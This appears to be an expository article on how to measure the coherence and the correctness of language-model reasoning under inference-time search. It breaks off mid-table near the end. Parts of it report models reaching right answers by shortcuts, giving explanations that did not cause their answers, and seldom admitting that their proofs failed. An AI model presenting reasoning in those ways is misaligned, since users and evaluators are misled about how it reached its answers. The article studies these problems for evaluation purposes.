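# Coherence and correctness in language-model reasoning produced by search at inference time

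## What coherence and correctness mean, and how search produces reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the text so far. On hard questions, such models tend to do better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. They often do better still with more computation, which can go into one longer chain of steps, many separate chains, or a tree of partial chains from which a program keeps the most promising. This extra work on a single question after training has ended is called search at inference time. It has raised accuracy, above all in mathematics and programming, but it can also produce long, orderly arguments for false conclusions. Finding out how often this happens requires measuring separately whether the reasoning is coherent and whether it is true.

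*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), a study of how such arguments sway automated judges, includes an example in which Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, was asked to name the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The model first placed the song on the album *American Idiot*, but it is on *21st Century Breakdown*. The model then introduced a fan with some connection to the band, named her as Amanda Kessel, added that she was the girlfriend of a friend of a band member, went over the question again and answered "Amanda Kessel". The right answer is Lisa Stelly. Tu and colleagues describe the text after the first error as "a locally consistent and plausible narrative", which seems fair because no sentence in it contradicts another.

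### Chains, steps and their properties

The intermediate text is the chain of reasoning, or trace. Evaluators split it into steps to analyse it, and there is no single right way to do this. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, list splitting at sentence boundaries, splitting at blank lines and having a second language model split the text. The choice affects the scores, because the same bad sentence may count as one bad step in five or one in thirty. Outsiders often cannot see the trace. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI has not published the raw chains of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy. When OpenAI's model solved a well-known open problem in mathematics in 2026, the company released a rewritten summary of the chain. A summary can be tidier than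 the original text, so scoring its coherence does not measure the coherence of the chain itself.

Coherence means that each step follows from, or at least fits with, earlier steps, without contradictions or unexplained jumps, even if the premises are false. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, points out that a reader can assess this property without looking at the world. Lee and Hockenmaier use the word more narrowly, calling a step coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails this test when nothing before it explains the 42, and a coherent chain with its steps shuffled fails for the same reason. They also warn that this judgement is partly subjective. Two teams annotated the same collection of science explanations, and only one marked the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary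 step.

Whether the "21 Guns" chain counts as coherent depends on the test. It passes a check for contradictions, but it might fail a stricter check that requires an origin for every item, because the name Amanda Kessel appears in the printed extracts only as something recalled. Whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand whether a recalled fact counts as a premise, which is allowed even if false, or as an unexplained jump.

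Validity is a stronger property that applies to the whole chain. A chain is valid if its stated premises entail its conclusion. Lee and Hockenmaier apply the word to single steps, which matters when comparing figures. A chain can be coherent and still invalid. For example, a model might compute n² + n + 41 for every whole number n from 0 to 10, note that each result is prime, and conclude that the formula always gives primes. The text reads smoothly, but eleven cases do not entail a rule, and at n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

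Correctness is agreement with the truth, and it can be judged for different parts of a response. Answer correctness is whether the final answer matches a reference, step correctness is whether each inference or calculation is right, and factual accuracy is whether the chain's claims about the world are true. The rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores a chain from 1 to 5 for coherence and separately for factuality, and full factuality requires every statement to be both accurate and grounded in the problem. A statement can be accurate but ungrounded, as when a chain uses the real price of a stamp in an exercise that stipulates a different one. Lee and Hockenmaier therefore treat groundedness, which is agreement with what the query states, as a separate criterion. In their example, a step that says Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the query gives 1955, and invalid if earlier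 steps say he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

### Four combinations

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the school exercise of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The answer is 30 cm.

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | 5² + 12² = 169, so the hypotenuse is 13. 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. | One leg is 5 and the hypotenuse is 12, so the other leg is √(144 − 25) ≈ 10.9. 5 + 12 + 10.9 = 27.9. |
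| **Incoherent** | The hypotenuse is 16. Adding the hypotenuse of 13 to the other two sides gives 30. | The hypotenuse is 13. Adding the hypotenuse of 16 to the other two sides gives 33. |

The chain that ends in 27.9 is a coherent error, meaning that it passes a stated coherence test but fails a stated correctness test. It contains one misreading of the question and no later mistakes, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error, but rereading the exercise will. The chain is also valid, since its conclusion follows from the misread premise.

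The chain that jumps from 16 to 13 and still reaches 30 comes from Barez and colleagues, who use it to illustrate a pattern that earlier researchers documented in real models. Such cases are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the ProcessBench benchmark, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics. So a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are correct. The table sorts chains by final answer, and sorting them by step correctness would move the 16-to-13 chain to the other column.

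Some errors are hard to classify as coherent or incoherent. If a chain contains "25 + 144 = 159" and uses 159 consistently afterward, a person reading for flow will probably accept it, but checking the sum with a calculator will reveal the error. Two studies that report different rates of coherent error may therefore have found the same errors but applied different tests.

Some experimental evidence suggests that explanations can be coherent without being true. Chacón Sartori had language models tune compilers, where they could observe little of what drove the results, and tune the settings of machine-learning runs, where they could observe a good deal. In the compiler task, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. In the machine-learning task, it was 30 points lower. He reports that the explanations read as equally coherent in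 both tasks. The size of the change in this gap between tasks is very uncertain, because he tested only two domains and the 95% interval runs from 33 to 91 points.

Coherence also differs from faithfulness, which Barez and colleagues define as giving a correct causal account of the computation that produced the answer. They note that a faithful chain may contain bad reasoning, because the model may have reasoned badly. (Some authors instead use "faithful" to mean consistent with the query and the earlier steps.) Conversely, a sound chain may have had nothing to do with the answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but then gave a coherent description of the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Quanta Magazine reports a study of openly available reasoning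 models in which between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answer. Researchers at OpenAI object that critical findings about older models may not carry over to current ones. One can measure coherence and correctness without settling this dispute, because both are properties of the text and the answer and can be scored without knowing what went on inside the model. But the scores don't justify claims about why the model answered as it did.

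### How search produces a chain

Every form of search generates text and then uses a rule to choose what to keep. That rule determines which chains of reasoning a reader sees, including which coherent errors.

**Revision within one long chain.** The model writes a step, adds it to its input, and writes the next step from the question and everything written so far. It may abandon an approach, try another, or recheck a result before it gives an answer. Developers usually train models to do this. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) calls it internal scaling because the training changes the model's parameters, either through worked examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a cruder method, which lengthens the chain by appending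 a cue such as "Wait" and letting the model continue.

The chain keeps whatever continuation the model makes likely given the text so far, even if it is wrong, because no outside program chooses among candidates here. Training shapes those probabilities, and in mathematics and code it can shift them towards correct results because a program can check the answers. It is less clear what would do the same for a question about a music video. The "Wait" cue adds no feedback on whether the answer was right, so the model rechecks it using the same stored knowledge. In the "21 Guns" chain, the model wrote "Let me make sure" and then confirmed the wrong name.

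*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version of **sampling with a vote**. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the chains of reasoning differ. A program extracts the final answer from each chain, discards the reasoning, and returns the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. That model is long out of date, but the procedure remains a common baseline.

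The method selects the most common answer. Wang and colleagues justify this with the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. If six chains out of ten solve the triangle correctly and three misread it, the vote returns 30, but if six misread it in the same way, it returns 27.9, supported by six coherent derivations. The coherence of the chains does not directly affect either result. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its chain, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, about the same as for the plain count, because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its chains. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, so it does not carry over easily to an essay or a proof.

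**Best-of-N with a verifier.** The model again writes N complete chains. A verifier, meaning any model or program that scores or accepts candidates, scores each chain, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A single good chain can win even if all the others agree on a different answer, which cannot happen in a vote. This may partly explain why *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found that performance kept improving with more samples well past the point where self-consistency levelled off.

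Best-of-N selects the candidate with the highest score, and what that score measures depends on the verifier. A program that runs the code or checks the proof selects for correctness in whatever it tests. Many verifiers are instead trained models. One common type, the process reward model, scores each step, and Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish two kinds of training data for it: annotations of whether each step is correct, and records of how often the model went on to reach the right answer from that step, which they call utility. A verifier trained on correctness annotations could give the 27.9 chain a nearly perfect score if it checks every calculation but misses the misreading of the question. A verifier trained on utility is more likely to give the first line a low score, since chains that begin that way tend to reach wrong answers, but it may not penalize a muddled step that usually leads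 to the right one.

**Tree search over partial chains.** Tree search starts selecting before any chain is complete. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) breaks the design into four choices: how large a step should be, how to generate candidates for the next step, how to evaluate a partial chain, and in what order to explore. Its clearest demonstration is the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes several first moves, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The same model then rates each resulting position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", doing so three times to make the rating more stable. The program keeps only the five best positions. From 4, 4 and 10, the move 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24.

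In May 2023, GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games with a single chain, 9% with a vote over 100 chains and 74% with the tree. The analysis of failures explains much of the gap. About 60% of the single chains were already lost after the first step, and a chain that only moves forward cannot undo that step. The depth-first version of the tree method follows the most promising branch until the evaluator judges it hopeless, then returns to the previous position.

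Later systems often use a separate verifier for evaluation. In beam search, as *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes it, the model writes N candidate first steps, the verifier keeps the best N/M, and the model writes M continuations of each, for a total of N. The cycle repeats until the chains end. A variant splits the work into N/M separate subtrees so that the remaining chains do not all descend from the same high-scoring early step.

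At every stage, tree search keeps the partial chains that an evaluator estimates are promising. In the Game of 24, a few trial calculations can support that estimate. Yao and colleagues also tried a creative-writing task with no right answer, in which GPT-4 wrote five plans for a passage and voted for the best. GPT-4 then scored the finished passages for coherence from 1 to 10, and human readers judged which of two passages was more coherent. Most factual questions probably fall between these two tasks. The more the evaluator has to rely on how a step reads, the closer the search comes to selecting for coherence itself. The reader sees only the surviving branch. Designers also combine these methods, for instance by running several self-revising chains in parallel and choosing among their answers.

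### Confabulation

Neurologists used the word "confabulation" for stories like the one about Amanda Kessel long before language models existed. The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the term to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished a spontaneous, dream-like kind from a "confabulation of embarrassment", which a patient uses to cover a gap in memory. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, whose memory was impaired by frontal brain damage. He correctly said that he was married with four children, but he also said that he had been married for four months, when it had been thirty years. When someone asked how he could have four children after four months, he answered that they were adopted. He wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but the second falsehood made the first consistent with his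 having four children.

A listener who lacks the facts has little chance of noticing that a coherent account is false. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had brought a friend to the neurology department, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

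Philosophers disagree about what makes such a story a confabulation. Older definitions require it to be false. Bortolotti prefers to require that it be ungrounded in the evidence, since a patient may say something true by accident. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, finds both definitions inadequate for memory and argues that an apparent memory is confabulated when it does not causally depend in the right way on an earlier representation of the event. For counting a model's errors, it is simplest to require that the content be both ungrounded and false, because a lucky guess does not lower accuracy.

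Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued for applying the word "confabulation" to language models because hallucinations are sensory experiences, which these models don't have. Physicians adopted the term in a broad sense. *Black Box Warning* defines confabulations as "coherent and confident but incorrect statements" and gives the example of a detailed plan that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote for treating a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis. The plan looked orderly, but it recommended starting antiretroviral drugs immediately, which a randomised trial had shown to increase deaths compared with waiting.

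Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when a model is asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their detector, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary. They explicitly exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. More recent technical work, such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, follows the same usage.

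The two senses of confabulation differ on coherent errors that are stable. A model that misreads the triangle in the same way every time confabulates in the physicians' sense but not in that of Farquhar and colleagues. A single printed chain can't show whether the "21 Guns" answer is a stable error; somebody would have to put the question to the model many more times and see whether Amanda Kessel appeared again. Any published rate of confabulation therefore needs a note on whether it includes wrong answers that recur in every sample.

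## Establishing whether the reasoning is correct

To measure how often a model reasons correctly, evaluators compare its output with a standard. The easiest to use is a reference answer. Evaluators can also label individual steps, check factual claims, have experts grade whole proofs or, most strictly, require formal proofs that a computer can verify. The choice of standard can greatly affect the result. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) tested 29 models on olympiad-level problems. xAI's Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of them, but only 6.0% of its solutions had both a right answer and steps that passed inspection.

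### Matching the final answer

A program extracts the model's answer and compares it with a reference. The program must recognize equivalent forms, such as 1/√2 and √2/2, but the check takes little computation and is usually reliable. The answer checker that Sheng and colleagues built agreed with human labels throughout their development set. A match shows only that the final answer is correct, so the chain that gave the hypotenuse as 16, switched to 13 and arrived at 30 would still be marked correct.

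A model can also reach the right answer by guessing it and checking that it fits. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this a form of "solution hacking", which they define as reaching the right answer while replacing an essential step of the intended reasoning with a shortcut. A model might extend a pattern from a few cases, recall a plausible formula and fit its constants, or try numbers until one works. In most of the chemistry shortcuts they found, the model proposed an answer, often from memory, and checked that it fit the data without ruling out alternatives.

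They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of very difficult questions. A panel of three models, using criteria refined against expert labels, then judged how each solution had reached its answer. Between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that counted as correct relied on a shortcut, depending on the model. These are the results for six of the eleven, with GPT-4.1 as a deliberately weak comparison:

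| Model | Right answer | Right answer, no shortcut | Share of right answers that used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the panel found them in 2.2% of those to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to HLE problems. For the strongest current version of each model family, the last two rates were lower, at 16.1% and 26.3%.

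However, some shortcuts are valid reasoning. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This argument is valid because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match settles the answer. Ren and colleagues object that the method bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. By contrast, checking a recalled formula against a single condition does not establish that the formula is correct if several other formulas would also satisfy that condition. The figures therefore count departures from the intended method, and only some of these are errors of reasoning.

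The panel also makes mistakes. On expert-labelled solutions, it missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, because misses outnumbered false alarms. This follows only where shortcuts are common. If the panel always erred at these rates, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out when about 30% of solutions used a shortcut, and the panel would report too many shortcuts when fewer did. Most of the current models in the table have reported rates below 30%. But the panel reported shortcuts in only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions everywhere. Its error rates evidently vary with the problems, so it is hard to say whether the reported rate for a particular model is too high or too low.

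A second experiment gives better evidence that some of the credited answers had little reasoning behind them. Ren and colleagues instructed three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The instruction also lowered the share of problems solved without a shortcut, but only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

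### Checking the steps

Evaluators can instead label each step as right or wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends mechanical checks where possible, such as recomputing the arithmetic. For mathematics, it also points to PRM800K, a large set of step labels for model-written solutions. Checking each step would catch the jump from 16 to 13, but it can miss a fault in the overall plan, because a model that tries candidates until one fits may carry out every trial correctly.

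Sheng and colleagues used language models to check the steps in solutions to 200 test problems. Each problem asks for either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so it has a definite answer. A solution passed only if its answer was right and four separate checkers found no conclusion drawn from a few examples, no logical gap, no improper rounding and no miscalculation. For the 24 models listed in the main results, the average score fell from 43.0% when only answers were graded to 5.0% when the steps were also checked. OpenAI's o1 fell from 62.5% to 8.0%, and its later model o3 from 37.0% to 21.0%.

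The checkers found logical gaps in 85.0% of solutions, but a gap need not contain anything false. A solution that asserts a true inequality without proving it fails in the same way as one that asserts a false inequality. Much of the drop therefore comes from missing justification, which matters a great deal in a proof and less in a calculation.

The checkers' errors could also accumulate, because a solution fails if any one checker rejects it. If four checkers each independently rejected 5% of sound solutions, together they would reject about 19%. Three of the actual checkers agreed with human labels at least 91% of the time. The arithmetic checker agreed only 71% of the time, but it passed 93% of solutions, so it can't have caused much of the fall. Errors of this size are far too small to explain a drop from 43% to 5%.

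The limit of 10,000 tokens probably hurt some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7.0% of the answers right in the main test, yet it scored 43% for answers and steps together in a later experiment on 40 of the problems. All these models are now out of date, and the gap between right answers and right chains may have narrowed since. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites older work that put the gap at about 16 percentage points, and a 2024 study in which it grew with model size. In the paper's own tests, the gap shrank for the best and largest models.

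A more basic difficulty with checking steps in ordinary language is that nobody has defined exactly what a correct chain must contain. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training models on chains in which every line has a precise meaning. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), the group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training chains were records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled to reach it and the estimated distance left to the goal. Each line of the record either adds a cell to the list or marks it as explored, and gives the cell's coordinates and both distances.

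A program can replay such a chain and find any line that A* would not have produced. It can check the answer separately, since a path is correct if every move goes from one free cell to an adjacent free cell and the last move reaches the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues could therefore identify correct answers with invalid chains without relying on anyone's impression of the text. They found such answers frequently, even in models trained only on correct chains.

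They then paired each training maze with the chain from a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant chains performed about as well as the others, and better on kinds of maze not seen in training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised accuracy but did not consistently make the chains more valid, and sometimes made them less so. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such chains as thoughts, suggests that this happens because the training favours whatever chains end in verified answers and does not specifically correct invalid steps.

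The results differ in grade-school mathematics, where *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked chains mechanically and found that, on problems like those in training, nearly every right answer came with a valid chain. Training on clean chains also substantially improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems. The maze results show that a model can give right answers after invalid chains. But the maze models had half a billion parameters and solved only mazes, so the results don't establish how often a large general-purpose model does this.

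### Checking factual claims

Many questions outside mathematics involve little or no derivation. For these, an evaluator can split the chain into factual claims and look each one up. In the "21 Guns" example, this would have caught the wrong album at the start and found no support for the story about Amanda Kessel. Claim checking can show that each claim agrees with the reference material, but not that the claims support the answer, since a chain of true statements about Green Day could still end with the wrong name.

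Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested for that missing support in *Beg to Differ*. They took chains that six models from the Llama and Qwen families had written for multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and government. They removed the final answer from each chain and had another model infer which option the remaining text supported. For questions in English, the inferred option differed from the original model's answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of all cases, and in 3.4% to 12.9% of cases where that answer was wrong. If support for the answer is the coherence test, at least 87% of each model's wrong answers in English were coherent errors. In Korean, where the models did worst, between 18.0% and 28.1% of the wrong answers lacked support.

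These rates are rough. The automated evaluator agreed with the human consensus on only 62.5% of a sample of 24 answers. Ovalle and colleagues also kept only cases in which the evaluator picked one of the four options, which probably removed some chains that supported none of them. Both problems could be serious when the rates are only a few percent.

### Grading whole proofs

The usual way to check a written proof is to have an expert read all of it. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges with experience of olympiad competition or selection graded the proofs as correct or incorrect, and 43% passed. The team also took problems from a benchmark that normally scores only the final answer, and graded the reasoning in the solutions with right answers. When a valid proof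 was required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%, although the two had similar answer accuracy.

The models rarely indicated that their proofs were incorrect. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

An expert's approval means that a qualified reader found no serious error, but experts sometimes miss errors. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 10% of the proofs, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of these. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this to 0.904 gives p ≈ 5%. If errors were equally likely in both directions, about one in fifteen of the proofs labelled correct would be wrong. The real error rate may be higher, because both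 judges are likely to miss a subtle mistake and therefore agree.

Models can do this grading at much lower cost. GPT-5 matched the human grades on 89.3% of a test set, close to the rate at which people agreed with each other, while GPT-4.1 matched them on 61.4%. Models may be less accurate when grading their own work. For example, o3 graded 83.1% of proofs correctly overall but only 76.9% of its own.

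*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested newer graders and reported their balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on correct proofs and on incorrect ones. A grader therefore can't score well by passing every proof. The results ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. One prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% and biased graders in general towards rejecting correct proofs. Under a different prompt, a grader filled in a missing justification when it should have marked the gap.

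Recent models score far higher on tests that demand both a right answer and a complete justification. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) applied this requirement to 382 competition problems. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4% of them, GPT-5.4 on 86.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60.7%. GPT-OSS-120B graded the solutions. It passed on only 41.1% of the problems itself, but when grading it first compared each answer with the reference. On 200 sampled solutions, its verdicts were right 93.5% of the time, judged against GPT-5.4's assessments with disagreements resolved by hand. The grader's 6.5% error rate is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.6% failure rate, so the test can no longer provide much information about how often the best model's proofs fail.

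The same study compared how concise and easy to follow the proofs were. When Petrov and colleagues included incorrect proofs, the eight less accurate models gained in 26 of 32 ratings because wrong proofs were often short and simple, so readability was no substitute for checking the argument.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can be checked without relying on a reader's judgement. The model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the axioms and definitions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) applied this standard to 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjectures had no reference answers, so resolving one meant proving either it or its negation in Lean. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures,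 and four other models resolved none.

Their checking program, Comparator, compiles each submission in isolation. It requires the theorem to be identical to a trusted copy, rejects unproved assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel. The evaluator has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment, but not the model.

People have to judge by reading whether the trusted copy means the same as the original problem, because nothing in this procedure establishes that. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 formal statements from a public library and generated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom then reviewed each generated statement. They also give an example from an earlier project, which involved part of Erdős problem 741. That part concerns "density", a word with several technical definitions. An AI system disproved the claim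 under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. Even if the Lean proofs are all correct, people can still disagree about whether the system answered Erdős's question.

Formal checking can also reject a correct argument because the model failed to translate it into Lean, particularly when Lean's mathematical library lacks a result that the argument needs. In mid-2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could prove almost 83% of a sample of university competition problems in ordinary language, whereas the best formal model solved less than 19% of the full benchmark. A low formal score can therefore reflect difficulty with Lean as well as with mathematics.

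The guarantee covers only the formal text, not the chain of reasoning that led the model to the proof or an explanation in ordinary language. Bloom wrote informal accounts of GPT-6 Astra's proofs, and he and Adamczewski describe these accounts as placeholders until experts prepare full papers. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical manuscripts raises the same issue on a larger scale, because only some of the manuscripts have Lean proofs. Where there is a Lean proof, someone still has to compare the formal theorem with the one in the manuscript. The other manuscripts need expert grading, which has its own error rates.

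### Choosing a standard

The appropriate level of checking depends on the claim being made. Matching the final answer is enough to show that a model gets sums right, but a claim that it proves theorems needs graded or formal proofs. Evaluators should name the level before looking at the outputs. Otherwise they could accurately report Grok 3 mini's accuracy on the inequality problems as either 71.5% or 6.0% by choosing the level that gives the figure they prefer.

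Studies that use a grader should report how often it accepts unsound chains and how often it rejects sound ones, using a sample that people have checked carefully. The two rates should be reported separately because wrongly accepted chains raise the measured share of sound reasoning, while wrongly rejected chains lower it. If a grader accepts a share *a* of sound chains, a share *f* of unsound ones and a share *q* of all chains, the share that is sound is about (*q* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*). For example, if a grader accepts 95% of sound chains, 20% of unsound ones and 40% of a model's output overall, the corrected estimate of the sound share is about 27%. The checked sample should come from the same models and the same kind of problems as the main test, because a grader that is reliable on easy exercises may not be reliable on olympiad proofs.

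## Scoring the coherence of a single chain of reasoning

A coherence check has only the question and the chain to work from, and researchers disagree about what it should look for. Some look for missing premises or contradictions, while others translate the steps into logic or have a second model score them. The method that needs the least computation only measures how similar neighbouring sentences are. One method can rate a wrong solution coherent while another rates it incoherent, so a coherence score means little unless the reader knows how it was computed.

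Lee and Hockenmaier sort the properties that such scores measure into four categories: groundedness (which some later papers call factuality), validity, coherence, and utility (how much a step helps to reach the right answer). Coherence and validity can differ, although many papers treat coherence as a kind of validity. In one of Lee and Hockenmaier's examples, deleting the third step of a correct solution makes the fourth incoherent because its precondition is missing. The fourth step is still valid because it follows from the question and the remaining steps.

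Lee and Hockenmaier's warning that coherence judgements are partly subjective applies more to some rules than to others. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) used a very lenient rule for a set of deliberately corrupted chains. Raters had to accept any recognisable attempt that discussed the right things and moved towards an answer, even if it contained logical errors or wrong numbers. Two raters using this rule reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The rule clearly separates coherence from correctness, but it rejects only text that is unreadable, irrelevant or gibberish. It would pass the triangle solution in which the hypotenuse changes from 16 to 13. Stricter rules catch such jumps, but they also require raters to decide how much explanation a step needs, a question on which the annotators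 of the science explanations disagreed.

### Five methods and one wrong solution

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, include a convenient specimen in the instructions for their error tagger. Of 200 students, 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both, and the task is to find how many like at least one of them. The wrong solution has three lines:

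- Students who like basketball: 200 × 0.4 = 80.
- Students who like chess: 200 × 0.3 = 60.
- Students who like basketball or chess: 80 + 60 = 140.

The right answer is 100, because 40 students like both and the solution counts them twice.

The most direct method checks preconditions, which are the facts and quantities that each step uses. The checker looks for each one in the question or an earlier step, then lists the steps that use anything it couldn't find. For simple arithmetic, a program can do this by treating each calculation as a link between numbers. Lee and Hockenmaier caution that this representation may not carry over to common-sense questions or more complex mathematics, so in those cases a person or a model has to trace where each fact or quantity came from.

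A second method uses an entailment model to detect contradictions. Such a model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) apply one to each pair of neighbouring sentences and record a contradiction whenever that is the model's top label. A chain with fewer flagged pairs counts as more coherent. This method takes little compute, but it misses contradictions between sentences that aren't next to each other. Şenol and colleagues also cite a study in which scores of this kind had a correlation of at most 0.453 with human judgements.

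Entailment models were already central to ROSCOE and ReCEval, two sets of metrics from 2023 that are now mainly of historical interest. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, both counted a step as valid if it did not contradict earlier ones. ReCEval also measured a step's utility, or how much it helps a model predict the answer, as the logarithm of the answer's probability with the step minus the logarithm without it. A step that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores log 4, or about 1.39, even if it does not follow from anything before it.

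For the third method, Samineni and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the problem and the solution. It translated the solution into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and then looked for errors. There are four possible tags:

- False Premise, for a misreading of the problem or an unsupported assumption.
- False Rule, for a wrong formula or inference, or a missing step.
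- Calculator Error, for wrong arithmetic.
- Format Error, for an answer that is not in the required box.

A solution with no tags counts as coherent.

The fourth method gives a judge model the question, the chain and a written rubric, and the judge scores the chain. Under the rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, a chain gets 5 for coherence if each step follows naturally from the previous one. The judge deducts points for abrupt transitions, missing connecting logic and references to things the chain never introduced.

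The last method compares neighbouring sentences without judging the reasoning. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program computes the cosine similarity of each neighbouring pair, which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Langner, Pihulski and colleagues average these similarities over the chain to measure how smoothly it reads (*What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, 2026).

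The table gives the verdicts on the basketball solution. The error tag comes from Samineni and colleagues. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions by hand, so an actual classifier or judge might give different ones.

| Method | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
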